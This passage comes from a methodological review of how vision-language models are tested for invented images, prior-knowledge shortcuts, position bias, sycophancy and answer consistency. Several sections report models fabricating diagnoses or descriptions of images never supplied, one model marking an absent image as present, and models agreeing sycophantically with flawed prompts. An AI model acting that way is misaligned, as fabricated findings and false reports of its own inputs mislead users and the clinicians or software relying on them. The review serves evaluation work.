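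GPT-5 then read each response and judged whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged above 60%. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a non-existent crowd.

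The rate depended heavily on the prompt. It rose to 90–100% for most models when Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, and it also rose sharply when they added a line saying that the request had one attachment. The same models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the developer interface, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment. Testers should therefore use the same interface and instructions that real users will have.

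The scoring is crude and can both overcount and undercount mirages. It counts a confident general answer as a mirage even if the answer describes no image, and it doesn't count an invented finding if "probably" comes before it.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the term covers two different failures. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores visual information. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist and answers from that.

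They looked for these in two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, by asking each question with and without its image. They labelled a response given with the image as mirage-like if the model reached the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model, when the image was missing, said it needed it. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the label from the numbers inside the network. They reworded questions to get pairs with the same image but opposite labels, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic.

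With these pairs, simple probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen on VQA-RAD, but 65% and 58% on MMMU-Pro, where guessing would give 50%. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the models mainly invent images on VQA-RAD but show a mix of the two failures on MMMU-Pro, which makes the probe less accurate.

To support this, they measured how much the question text helps a model towards the correct answer a*:

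PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, this Prior Harnessing Index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, the MMMU-Pro questions typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable, and the VQA-RAD questions made it less probable. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that drew mirage-like responses as unanswerable without the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro.

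One of their own results counts against the idea. If two mechanisms were interfering with the probes, training only on questions that need the image, or only on those that don't, should have helped, but it did not. They reply that people and models need the image for different things. They reasonably present the two-failure account as a hypothesis.

Their best probes reached 96–97% accuracy on VQA-RAD, but some of that accuracy probably comes from how the probes and labels were constructed. The probes used the difference between the network's states with and without the image, and the labels came from comparing its responses with and without the image.

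Even after testers delete the items that can be solved from the text alone, a model may still invent an image when the text offers no clue. For each response without an image, a tester should record whether the answer is correct and, separately, whether the model describes something it can't have seen.

### Why a medical study found a much lower rate

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe and diagnose a user's chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin mole. Each of the 11,700 requests stated that one image was attached, but none was. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study (Sapio, 2026, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*), the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases and declined in the other 82%.

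That average combines very different rates across models. Vohra's breakdown works out at roughly half of the requests for GPT-5.4, about 4% for Claude and under 1% for Gemini.

The false statement about an attachment should have raised the rate, so something else must explain why it is so far below 60%. The answer format may be one reason. Vohra required a structured record with a field for whether an image was present and a diagnosis field that could be left empty, which made it easy for the models to decline. The models were also newer, which may have lowered the rate, although Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions sometimes had higher mirage rates than older ones.

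The closest comparison is between two versions of Gemini. Asadi and colleagues had given Gemini 3 Pro nearly the same request, without the structured record, and diseases made up the largest share of the results. When Vohra's prompt gave no details about the patient, Gemini 3.1 Pro offered a diagnosis for about 6% of the chest X-rays and 2% of the moles. Most of that drop must come from the new version, the format or both, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

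The results also depend on the choice of questions. Phantom-0 has 200 questions on many subjects, while Vohra repeated three basic requests with 13 patient descriptions, 100 times each. With so few requests, changing one word can greatly change the average. When the patient was a 65-year-old white man, Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of responses about a "skin mole" and in none about a "skin lesion". A similar change in wording hardly affected GPT-5.4.

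Scoring differences can't explain the gap, because they would have the opposite effect. In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still gave melanoma in the diagnosis field. Vohra counted these as inventions. The Phantom-0 judge reads the prose, so it would not have counted them, but hospital software that reads the diagnosis field would have received a melanoma diagnosis. Claude also recorded an image as present in all 100 of its records for this patient, so checking that field wouldn't catch the error either.

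The diagnoses depended on the patient's description. Claude never diagnosed a mole when the prompt didn't describe the patient. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of responses about the chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black men and women. Rewording the request changed GPT-5.4's diagnoses only about a fourteenth as much as changing the patient's description did. Melanoma and sarcoidosis are more common in the groups concerned, and Vohra's design can't separate a learned stereotype from knowledge of disease rates, but neither justifies diagnosing an image the model never received.

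### Developers' own missing-image tests

OpenAI has run a version of this test for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It removes the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and counts how often the model answers anyway. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the older o3 answered 87% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning on answered 9% of the time. During training, OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting when it could not complete a task, including when images were missing.

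The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later for GPT-5.2, separates prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer from more lenient ones:

| Model (reasoning on) | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI says that instructions such as "Only output an integer" left no room to decline, and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following them. This explains only part of the problem, since GPT-5.2 also did 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. (GPT-5's 9% may not be comparable with either row, because OpenAI did not split that result by output rules.) To find out whether a model notices a missing image, testers should use prompts with both strict and lenient output rules, particularly if the real application requires a bare number.

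Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deceptive responses in ordinary use fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. The two trends can coexist because few ordinary requests are missing an image. The baseline safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) include no missing-image rate. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in a sample of real conversations and estimated how often the new replies were deceptive. That is a sensible way to estimate everyday behaviour, but it could easily miss failures on the rare requests that are missing an image, and GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in about half of Vohra's requests. Anyone whose software sometimes loses an attachment will have to run the test on their own system.

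## Testing for shortcuts when the image is present

A model that has the image can still base its answer on something else, such as its general knowledge of the subject, the wording of the question or the order of the answer options. To detect these shortcuts, a tester changes the suspected cue and checks whether the answer changes too.

### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

A picture that contradicts common knowledge shows whether a model relies on the image or on what it already knows. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a benchmark of such pictures. It includes dogs with five legs, an Adidas-style logo with a fourth stripe, altered flags and game boards, and optical illusions. Each of the 464 pictures comes in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Many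 earlier tests put a false claim in the question, so a wrong answer could have come from that claim rather than from the model's knowledge.

Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) were first tested on 66 unaltered pictures. All five recognised every subject and gave the usual count for each. This check matters because a model can answer "four" from prior knowledge only if it has learned that pumas have four legs.

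Each altered picture was also paired in advance with the wrong answer that common knowledge would produce. If a model's answers for five-legged dogs are scattered between three and seven, it is probably bad at counting. If nearly all of them are "four", it is biased towards that number.

The models' mean accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the expected wrong one. That mean includes yes/no questions about illusions, on which they scored 50.87%, about chance. They averaged about 11% on the other six kinds of picture and 2.12% on animal legs. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

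Vo and colleagues also asked the models directly, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were always right on the unaltered pictures but only 25.11% of the time on the altered ones. But a model that says "yes" to everything would score 100% on the unaltered pictures and 0% on the altered ones, so a tester should also ask whether the animal has five legs.

GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly poorly. Giving the models worked examples of altered animals did not help, although examples helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different models and examples, so a tester shouldn't assume that either result applies to a new model.

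### Distinguishing a shortcut from poor eyesight

A model that overlooks the fifth leg will also answer "four". The check on unaltered pictures doesn't rule this out, because a model can answer correctly for a normal puma without counting its legs.

Poor visual perception probably explains some of the errors. Accuracy was 0.44% on car logos and 17.57% on shoe logos, perhaps because the car logos are smaller. But poor perception can't easily explain the errors on pictures with an element removed. Overlooking details would make a model undercount the stripes on a flag, so it doesn't explain why a model would count a stripe that has been removed.

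When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. They conclude that the background prompts the familiar answer, though an object on its own is also easier to see. The share of expected wrong answers fell by almost twice as much as accuracy rose, so the models often replaced the familiar number with a different wrong one, which suggests that they also had trouble counting.

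They also trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the extra leg was detectable at that stage. The encoders must have come from other models, because the weights of the five main models are not public. The result also doesn't show that a language model can use everything a purpose-built classifier can detect.

A more direct control is to show the same detail, at the same size and sharpness, on an unfamiliar object. For example, a tester could photograph three or four stripes on a famous brand's shoe and on a plain card.

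| Right answers | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe with the usual three stripes | 100% | 100% |
| Shoe with four stripes | 20% | 20% |
| Card with three stripes | 95% | 40% |
| Card with four stripes | 90% | 25% |

Models C and D have the same scores on the shoes. Model C can count four stripes but usually doesn't when it recognises the brand. Model D can't reliably count stripes, and its perfect score on the ordinary shoe comes from its prior knowledge of the brand. Model D may rely on that knowledge because its visual perception is poor, so a tester can't conclude that it would still do so if it could read the picture accurately.

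It also helps to report wrong answers other than the one the bias predicts. *CounterCount* (2026), a test with 554 pairs of pictures, classifies each answer to an altered picture as correct, biased or another error. A large number of other errors suggests that the model has trouble counting. A small number is harder to interpret, because a model that simply misses one added item also gives the "biased" answer.

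### Keeping the picture and changing the rules

Another way to separate perception errors from shortcuts is to keep the image the same and change the rule in the prompt. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 models on images of finished boards from four games, including noughts and crosses and Connect Four. The prompt gave either the usual rule or its reverse, so that three in a row loses at noughts and crosses, and asked who had won or lost. Accuracy averaged 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. Alam calls this semantic fixation, meaning that a model keeps the usual interpretation after the prompt has replaced it.

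The 14.6-point gap understates the problem, because many models misread the boards under either rule. Suppose a model reads the board correctly with probability S, its accuracy under the usual rule, and wrongly applies the usual rule to a share f of the reversed items. With only two players to choose from, a misread board and the wrong rule cancel out, so its accuracy on reversed items is

I = (1 − f)S + f(1 − S), which gives f = (S − I) / (2S − 1)

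GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and 76.4%, so f is about 15%. Molmo2-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 63.3% and 34.1%. Its f comes out slightly above 100%, which is impossible but close to the 100% expected of a model that always applies the usual rule. These are rough estimates because they combine four games of different difficulty. Under the formula, a model that reads boards at chance (S = 50%) will show no gap whichever rule it applies, so inaccurate board reading can hide a shortcut.

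Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words KAP and POM, and the gap shrank to 2.3 points. When the prompt explained that KAP meant a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, the gap grew back to 12.7 points. The models could therefore apply a reversed rule, but they often failed to when the words carried their usual associations.

The gap was still 10.6 points when Alam replaced the picture with a board typed out as text. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on vision, and semantic fixation is better described as knowledge overriding an instruction than as knowledge overriding an image. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to 85.0% and 74.1% but left a gap of 10.9 points.

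Alam tried a similar approach on parts of VLMBias, turning pictures upside down or calling the legs and stripes "items". Making the picture or question less familiar reduced errors too, although turning a picture upside down also changes what the model has to see.

### Wording that gives the answer away

Singla and colleagues kept 540 images fixed and changed the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. Three were based on the original question or on simpler questions about the same image. The fourth was based on the image alone, so that it couldn't contain clues carried over from the original wording. Eleven models answered them all.

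Every model did worst on the questions written from the image. Average accuracy fell from 56.9% on the original questions to 25.0% on these, and individual models lost 25 to 40 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% to 35.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%.

Singla and colleagues attribute the differences to how much each wording lets a model answer from text, but their own test without images makes this doubtful. The six open-weight models tested this way answered only 5–9% of questions correctly, even with the original wording. When the wording changed, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.0% with images and from 8.7% to 3.9% without them, so answering from text can explain only about 5 of the 27 points it lost with images.

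Difficulty more likely explains most of the loss. The prompt for the image-based questions asked for extremely challenging questions, and Claude rated their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals. They were also hard for Gemini, which wrote them. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of its answers to these questions, compared with 12–22% for the other variants. The original wording may also have helped models find the relevant part of the picture, and a test without images can't detect that effect.

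To isolate the effect of a hint in the question, a tester should compare two wordings that ask for the same fact. For example, the tester could show a model a photograph of a green banana on a plate and ask either "What colour is the banana?" or "What colour is the fruit on the plate?" The photograph and the correct answer are the same, but only the first question names a fruit that is usually yellow. If the model answers "yellow" more often to the first question, the wording is affecting its answers.

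### Separating knowledge from text in the prompt

A question can also contain a false statement about the image, and a model that answers wrongly may have accepted the statement or relied on its own knowledge. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes by using questions where each leads to a different answer. In one example, the picture shows a drone with eight propellers, the text implies six, and most drones have four. The model must choose between 4, 6 and 8.

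The test included an item only if the model chose the usual answer both when the image, the text and common knowledge all agreed and when it saw only a question about what is usual. The table shows how often the answers from four of the 11 open-weight models matched each source.

| Model | Image | Prior knowledge | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 18.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 28.3% | 1.8% |
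| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 33.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% |

All 11 models chose the answer that matched prior knowledge more often than the one in the text. Even Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, both from 2026, chose the prior-knowledge answer in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases or more. Their scores are much better than those on VLMBias, but choosing from three options is easier than open-ended counting, partly because the options include the right number.

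Passing the checks doesn't show that a model can count eight propellers, because when all three sources agree, it can choose the right answer without examining the picture. A model that can't count them may choose "4" as the most plausible guess.

The answer from prior knowledge is also always option A, both in the checks and in the two rounds of conflict tests. Between the rounds, Lu and colleagues swapped the positions of the image's answer and the text's answer but kept the prior-knowledge answer at A. A model that always answered A would pass both checks and then appear to rely entirely on prior knowledge. The figures in that column may therefore be too high, and measuring by how much would require changing the order of the options.

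### Rotating the answer options

Preferences for certain options are common enough to make this a real concern. Lu and colleagues cite work by Zheng and others showing that language models can favour a letter such as A regardless of which answer it labels. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas found selection bias of this kind in vision-language models, in a study presented at the 2025 EMNLP conference.

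To test for position bias, the tester asks each question once with the correct answer in each position and calculates accuracy separately for each position. With four options, this takes four versions of each question. If position has no effect, the four scores should differ only by chance.

The scores can also give an estimate of how much the model knows. Suppose it knows the answer to a share s of the items and, on the rest, picks position j with probability bⱼ whatever is there. Its accuracy when the correct answer is in position j is

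Aⱼ = s + (1 − s)bⱼ

The probabilities bⱼ add up to 1, so summing over k positions gives

s = (A₁ + … + Aₖ − 1) / (k − 1)

A hypothetical model scores 70% when the correct answer is A, 52% when it is B or C, and 46% when it is D. The scores add up to 2.20, so s = (2.20 − 1)/3, or 40%. On the other 60% of items, the model picks A half the time, B and C a fifth of the time each, and D a tenth of the time. Its average score across the four positions is 55%, but it would score 70% on a benchmark where the correct answer was always A.

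Like the correction for guessing used with text-only scores, s is only a summary. The position scores don't depend on the assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses.

Rotating the options changes each option's letter and position together. To find out which one influences the model's answers, the tester can keep the options in place and change only their labels, for example to C, A, D, B. The tester should also repeat some items unchanged to measure how much the answers vary from sampling alone.

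In a conflict test such as VTK-Bench, all three answers need to change position, not just the correct one. Using all six possible orders puts each answer in each position twice.

### Biases named after human ones

Some tests use terms from human psychology for a model's errors. *VLM Reality Check* (also called RealityCheck-VLM) has 95,317 automatically generated questions in 14 categories that it calls cognitive biases. Most of these categories are visual skills, such as counting, judging texture and recognising partly hidden objects, and none covers anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate.

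Its results also contain a contradiction. When an object is removed, the largest loss for any one model on counting questions is 25.3 points, but the reported average loss across all models is 38.7 points. An average can't exceed the largest value, so its scores are a poor basis for comparing models until someone explains the difference.

AIpsych, the benchmark introduced by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, comes closer to testing a human bias. It asks about the colour and position of an object but offers only flawed options. If the model picks one, it gets the question again, followed by "Is there any mistake in the first question?" It then gets both once more with an instruction not to be sycophantic, that is, not to agree just to please the user. The two answers about a mistake determine the label:

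| Without the instruction | With the instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Authority bias |
| No | Yes | Type I sycophancy |
| Yes | Yes | Type II sycophancy |
| Yes | No | Logical inconsistency |

A later version, *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases*, covers 35 model variants. Larger models generally showed less authority bias and more sycophancy. GPT-4o showed authority bias in 4.1% of responses and type II sycophancy in 66.4%.

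The models' answers aren't enough to justify AIpsych's labels. A model that can't tell the cup is pink will miss the mistake in both versions of the question, and AIpsych will record this as authority bias. A plain question about the cup's colour would reveal the problem, but AIpsych doesn't include one. Smaller models probably perceive images less accurately, so authority bias may decline with size because perception improves. Type II sycophancy could also be ordinary instruction-following, since a model that picks one of the given options and then points out the mistake has followed both instructions.

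The later version supports its distinction between sycophancy and authority bias with attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that a model gives most weight. In the sycophancy example, the model attends to the right object, while in the authority-bias example it attends to a place the prompt wrongly suggested. But a model that can't find the object might also attend to the place the prompt suggests.

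People who defer to authority find a claim more persuasive when it comes from someone of higher standing. AIpsych never changes who is asking. A tester could ask a neutral question first, then add the same false claim, attributed to an expert, to a stranger or to no one. If the expert's claim has no more effect than the others, the model is following the text, and "authority bias" is the wrong name for this behavior.

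*Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024) partly does this by recording the model's answer before a user wrongly "corrects" it. Its training methods for reducing sycophancy also made models less likely to accept corrections. A test of deference therefore needs valid corrections as well as false ones, or a model that never changes its answer will get the best score.

Anchoring needs a similar design. The tester shows the model a jar of sweets, asks whether it holds more or fewer than 50, and then asks for an estimate. In a separate conversation, the tester does the same with 200. If the average estimates are 90 and 120, raising the anchor by 150 has raised the estimate by 30, or 20% of the difference between the anchors. The prompt should state that the number was drawn at random, because a user's own guess could be useful evidence. The tester should also repeat the test with a jar whose contents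 the model can count accurately. If the effect disappears there, the model is relying on the anchor when it can't count the sweets accurately.

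## Measuring whether answers agree with each other

When two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so consistency tests are useful even on unlabelled images. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both answers may be wrong.

A tester can ask for agreement in several ways, and each kind of failure points to a different problem.

| What the tester does | What the answers should do | What a failure shows |
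|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same request | Match | Chance in sampling, or in the steps the model takes, changes the answer |
| Rewords the question | Match | The wording affects the answer, if rewording causes more disagreement than repeating does |
| Asks logically linked questions | Fit together | The model is not answering both from one correct reading of the picture |
| Changes the answer format | Pick the same content | The model prefers certain replies, such as "yes", or handles one format badly |
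| Shows another view of the scene | Fit together where the views overlap | The model does not connect what it sees in the two pictures |

Sampling affects every row, so a tester should run the repeats first. Suppose a model gives the same answer 92% of the time when a question is repeated and 85% of the time when it is reworded. Of the 15 points of disagreement after rewording, about 8 then come from sampling and about 7 from the wording.

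### Repeats of one question

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests current models on 161 tasks about scientific images. The models can run code and enlarge or crop the images. Each model attempts every task three times and gets credit for a task only if all three answers are right.

Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% on all three runs, while Astra solved 63%. Kimi was right on some runs and wrong on others for about 30% of the tasks, compared with about 12% for Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, with 103 tasks (64%), only two more than Astra.

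Most tasks were fairly stable even for Kimi. If every task had the same chance of success, a model that solved three-quarters of them at least once in three runs would succeed on 37% of runs and solve only 5% of tasks all three times. The actual figures are much higher because a model nearly always solves many of the tasks and almost never solves others.

The score also depends on the number of runs. A model that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting it right three times in a row, but only a 35% chance of ten in a row. And because the score counts correct answers, it treats three identical wrong answers and three different ones alike. (Agreement between runs can also serve as a confidence score, which is a separate use.)

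A task that asks for the molecular-weight range of a faint protein spot in a gel shows how an answer could change between runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the spot at about 48.7 kilodaltons and the printed label beside it at about 53, and chose the correct range of 40–50. Grok 4.7 viewed images 20 times but seems to have measured from the label, and answered 50–70. A model that measured the spot on one run and the label on the next would give contradictory answers even if it read the scale correctly both times.

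### Different wordings of the same fact

Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, asked models about the same simple fact in eight ways. Their TableTest images show two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. There is one image for every ordered pair of 64 objects, or 64 × 63 = 4,032 images. The team tested three open-weight models, now old, that could each name at least 96% of the objects when shown them one at a time. The table gives accuracy for six of the eight question types.

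| Question type | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A to the left of or to the right of B? | 98% | 85% | 51% |
| True or false: A is to the left of B | 86% | 95% | 50% |
| Choose a correct statement from four | 86% | 84% | 16% |
| Choose a statement that does not hold from four | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| Fill in the direction: A is to the ___ of B | 74% | 84% | 52% |
| Fill in both objects: the ___ is to the left of the ___ | 26% | 39% | 36% |

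These figures show the minimum rate at which a model contradicts itself. If it is right on a share p of the images with one wording and a share q with another, its answers must conflict on at least |p − q| of the images. Llama's 98% and 44% imply conflicts on at least 54% of the images. The true rate may be higher because the model can make errors on different images with each wording, so a tester should compare the answers image by image.

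Llama scored low on statements that do not hold, although it could usually follow the negative instruction. When Khemlani and colleagues replaced the picture with two sentences describing the table, it chose correctly 85% of the time. It could also usually identify which object was on the left, but it often failed when it had to do both.

An average can also hide a model's tendency to give the same answer every time. When filling in the direction, InstructBLIP probably wrote "left" about nine times in ten, whatever the picture showed. It was right 92% of the time when the sentence named the left-hand object first, where the correct word is "left", and 12% of the time when it named the right-hand object first, where the correct word is "right". The average is 52%, which looks like guessing.

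### Logically linked questions

*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConVBench, which has 686 images with two linked questions each. It covers six categories: action and state, complex counting, spatial reasoning, causes and intentions, commonsense reasoning, and time perception.

They chose most of the images by searching captions for keywords. Searching for "mirror", for example, finds scenes where a model might count reflections as people. For spatial reasoning, they required at least five objects in each image. A vision-language model then received each image with its caption and the positions of its objects, and wrote a direct question, usually yes/no, and an indirect one with two options. For commonsense reasoning, the model wrote a second question to pair with one from an existing dataset.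 Human annotators checked every pair against its image and kept, corrected or discarded it.

In one pair, the questions are whether the batter has hit the ball and whether the ball is flying towards or away from the batter. A model answered "yes" and "towards", which Jing and colleagues count as a contradiction.

They call such questions logically equivalent, but the equivalence often depends on the picture. If the batter swings and misses, the ball also flies away. A model that answers "no" and "away" has described a possible scene, but ConVBench marks the pair inconsistent because one answer is right and the other wrong.

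ConVBench's consistency score counts a pair of answers as consistent if both are right or both are wrong, without comparing them with each other. This works when the questions are strictly equivalent and each has only two possible answers, since two wrong answers then agree. Otherwise, two wrong answers can contradict each other and still count as consistent. Suppose three people stand in front of a mirror, and a model answers first that there are two people and then that there are more than three. Both answers are wrong and they can't both be true, but the pair would count as consistent. A better scorer would list what each answer implies about the scene and check whether both can be true.

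The second measure, robust accuracy, is the share of pairs with both answers right. It is low for models that are consistent only because they are usually wrong. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny was more consistent than the much larger InternVL3-14B (62.08% versus 56.11%), but its robust accuracy was 4.38%. Guessing between two options on both questions would give about 25%, so many of its answers probably failed for another reason, such as a format that the scoring did not accept.

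### Correcting consistency for chance

An accurate model will be consistent most of the time even if its errors are unrelated, simply because both answers are usually right. To see how much agreement remains after allowing for this, let C be the consistency and R the robust accuracy. Exactly one answer is right in a share 1 − C of the pairs, so the average accuracy per question is

a = R + (1 − C)/2

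Jing and colleagues trained a model of their own, ConVLM-7B, which had 73.36% consistency and 66.83% robust accuracy. Its accuracy per question was therefore 66.83 + 13.32, or about 80%. If it is equally accurate on both questions and its errors are independent, the expected consistency is

E = a² + (1 − a)² = 0.642 + 0.039 ≈ 0.68

The model's actual consistency is only about 5 points higher. Dividing this excess by the largest possible excess gives a chance-corrected score:

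κ = (C − E)/(1 − E) = (0.734 − 0.682)/(1 − 0.682) ≈ 0.16

Statisticians use the same kind of correction, called kappa, to measure agreement between human raters. A score of 0 means an error on one question doesn't change the chance of an error on the other, and 1 means that whenever one answer is wrong, the other is too.

| Model | Consistency | Robust accuracy | Accuracy per question | Expected consistency | κ |
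|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 71.0% | 82.7% | 71.3% | 0.19 |
| ConVLM-7B | 73.4% | 66.8% | 80.2% | 68.2% | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.2% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 61.1% | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 62.1% | 4.4% | 23.3% | 64.2% | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.9% | 33.2% | 62.3% | 53.0% | −0.24 |

A model that misread the scene and answered both questions from that misreading would get both wrong. The low scores suggest that most errors arise separately, as the model handles each question. Even 0.16 may overstate the link between errors, because some pictures are harder than others, and this alone makes errors cluster.

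The inputs are averages over the six categories, which differ in size. For ConVLM-7B, calculating κ within each category and then averaging also gives about 0.16. The category values range from about 0 on commonsense reasoning to 0.34 on counting. With only 100 to 176 pairs per category, each value has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so the differences between categories may be due to chance.

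The assumption of equal accuracy on both questions matters more. If the two accuracies are a + d and a − d, the expected consistency falls by 2d² and κ rises. A 20-point difference (d = 0.1) would raise ConVLM-7B's κ to 0.21. Unequal accuracy could also explain Qwen2.5-VL-3B's negative κ. Independent errors would produce its 41.9% consistency if it were right on 86% of one kind of question and 39% of the other. Testers should report the accuracy for each kind of question separately.

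κ is a diagnosis and should not be used to rank models. A model that gets half the pairs entirely right and half entirely wrong scores 1, while for a model that makes no errors, κ is undefined.

The training results for ConVLM-3B show why. This model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on question pairs written by GPT-4.1, with rewards for correct and for consistent answers. Its consistency rose from 41.89% to 69.34%, but its accuracy per question also rose from 62% to 80%, and its κ is still only about 0.05. Training on other data raised consistency only to 49.89%, so much of the gain probably came from practice on questions like those in ConVBench. Some of the improvement carried over to V\*Bench, a separate visual benchmark, where accuracy rose from 64.39% to 80.21%.

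### Pairs whose answers should differ

Consistency can also require a model to change its answer. Each group in *NaturalBench* has two photographs and two questions, and the correct answer to each question differs between the photographs. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, answered 86.1% of the individual photograph-question pairs correctly. It answered a question correctly for both photographs 73.4% of the time, and both questions correctly for one photograph 75.0% of the time. It got all four pairs right in 55.1% of the groups.

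If o3's errors were independent, its accuracy of 86.1% would give 74.1% (0.861²) for pairs and 55.0% (0.861⁴) for groups. The low group score therefore adds almost nothing to what o3's accuracy implies. GPT-4o answered correctly for both photographs 64.4% of the time, slightly below the 66.6% that independent errors would give. A tendency to repeat an answer would have this effect.

The probabilities behind the answers contain more information. Normally, the model's answer is whichever option it rates more probable. *NaturalBench* also tests what happens if the cut-off moves for each question until the model has to give different answers for the two photographs. GPT-4o then got 94.0% of these pairs right, up from 65.0% in the same analysis. In most of the failed pairs, it had given "yes" a higher probability for the right photograph, but the difference was too small to change its answer.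 (The 94.0% is not a fair test score, since the method uses the fact that the answers differ, which also raises the success rate of guessing from 25% to 50%.)

### Asking one question in several formats

ConBench tests the same content with yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. According to *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's main score gives credit only if all three answers are correct, so scoring requires an answer key.

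The VL-LCM metric needs no answer key. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then a separate yes/no question about each option. If it chooses "red" from the list, it should also answer yes to "red" and no to every other colour.

For option k, let M(k) be the probability that the model chooses it from the list and Y(k) the probability that it answers "yes" when asked about it alone. The yes/no answers support option k to the extent that the model accepts k and rejects its strongest rival:

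J(k) = √( Y(k) × min over i ≠ k of [1 − Y(i)] )

The metric combines this with the multiple-choice probability and takes the best-supported option:

VL-LCM = max over k of √( M(k) × J(k) )

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the colour of a car:

| Option | Chosen from the list, M | "Yes" when asked alone, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Orange | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Brown | 0.06 | 0.10 |
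| Blue | 0.04 | 0.05 |

For red, the strongest rival is orange, which the model rejects with probability 0.40. J is therefore √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60, and the score is √(0.70 × 0.60) = 0.65. The other options score lower, so the item's VL-LCM is 0.65. If the model accepted orange with probability 0.05, the score would rise to 0.79.

The calculation never uses the car's actual colour. If the car is brown, the model is wrong and the score is still 0.65.

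For groups like those in *NaturalBench*, the model also has to choose between two statements for one image, and between two images for one statement. Gu and colleagues compare each choice with the yes/no answers. For an image and statements 1 and 2, the support for statement 1 is

[ M(1) × (1 − M(2)) × Y(1) × (1 − Y(2)) ]^(1/4)

They calculate the same for statement 2, take the larger value and average over the four choices in the group.

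Gu and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on six datasets. Because VL-LCM is meant to replace labels, they checked whether it ranks models the way labelled scores do. They compared it with F1, a labelled score that combines multiple-choice accuracy with accuracy on the yes/no questions, and found correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. Part of this correlation arises because both scores use the same answers. VL-LCM's correlation with ordinary accuracy was much lower on two datasets, at 0.55 on ConBench and 0.54 on MMMU.

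On MMMU, LLaVA-1.6-13B had the lowest accuracy of the 11 models (37.07%) but the third-highest VL-LCM. InternVL-3.0-8B was second in accuracy (55.37%) but only seventh on VL-LCM. A team that used VL-LCM to choose a model for multiple-choice questions could therefore pick a less accurate one.

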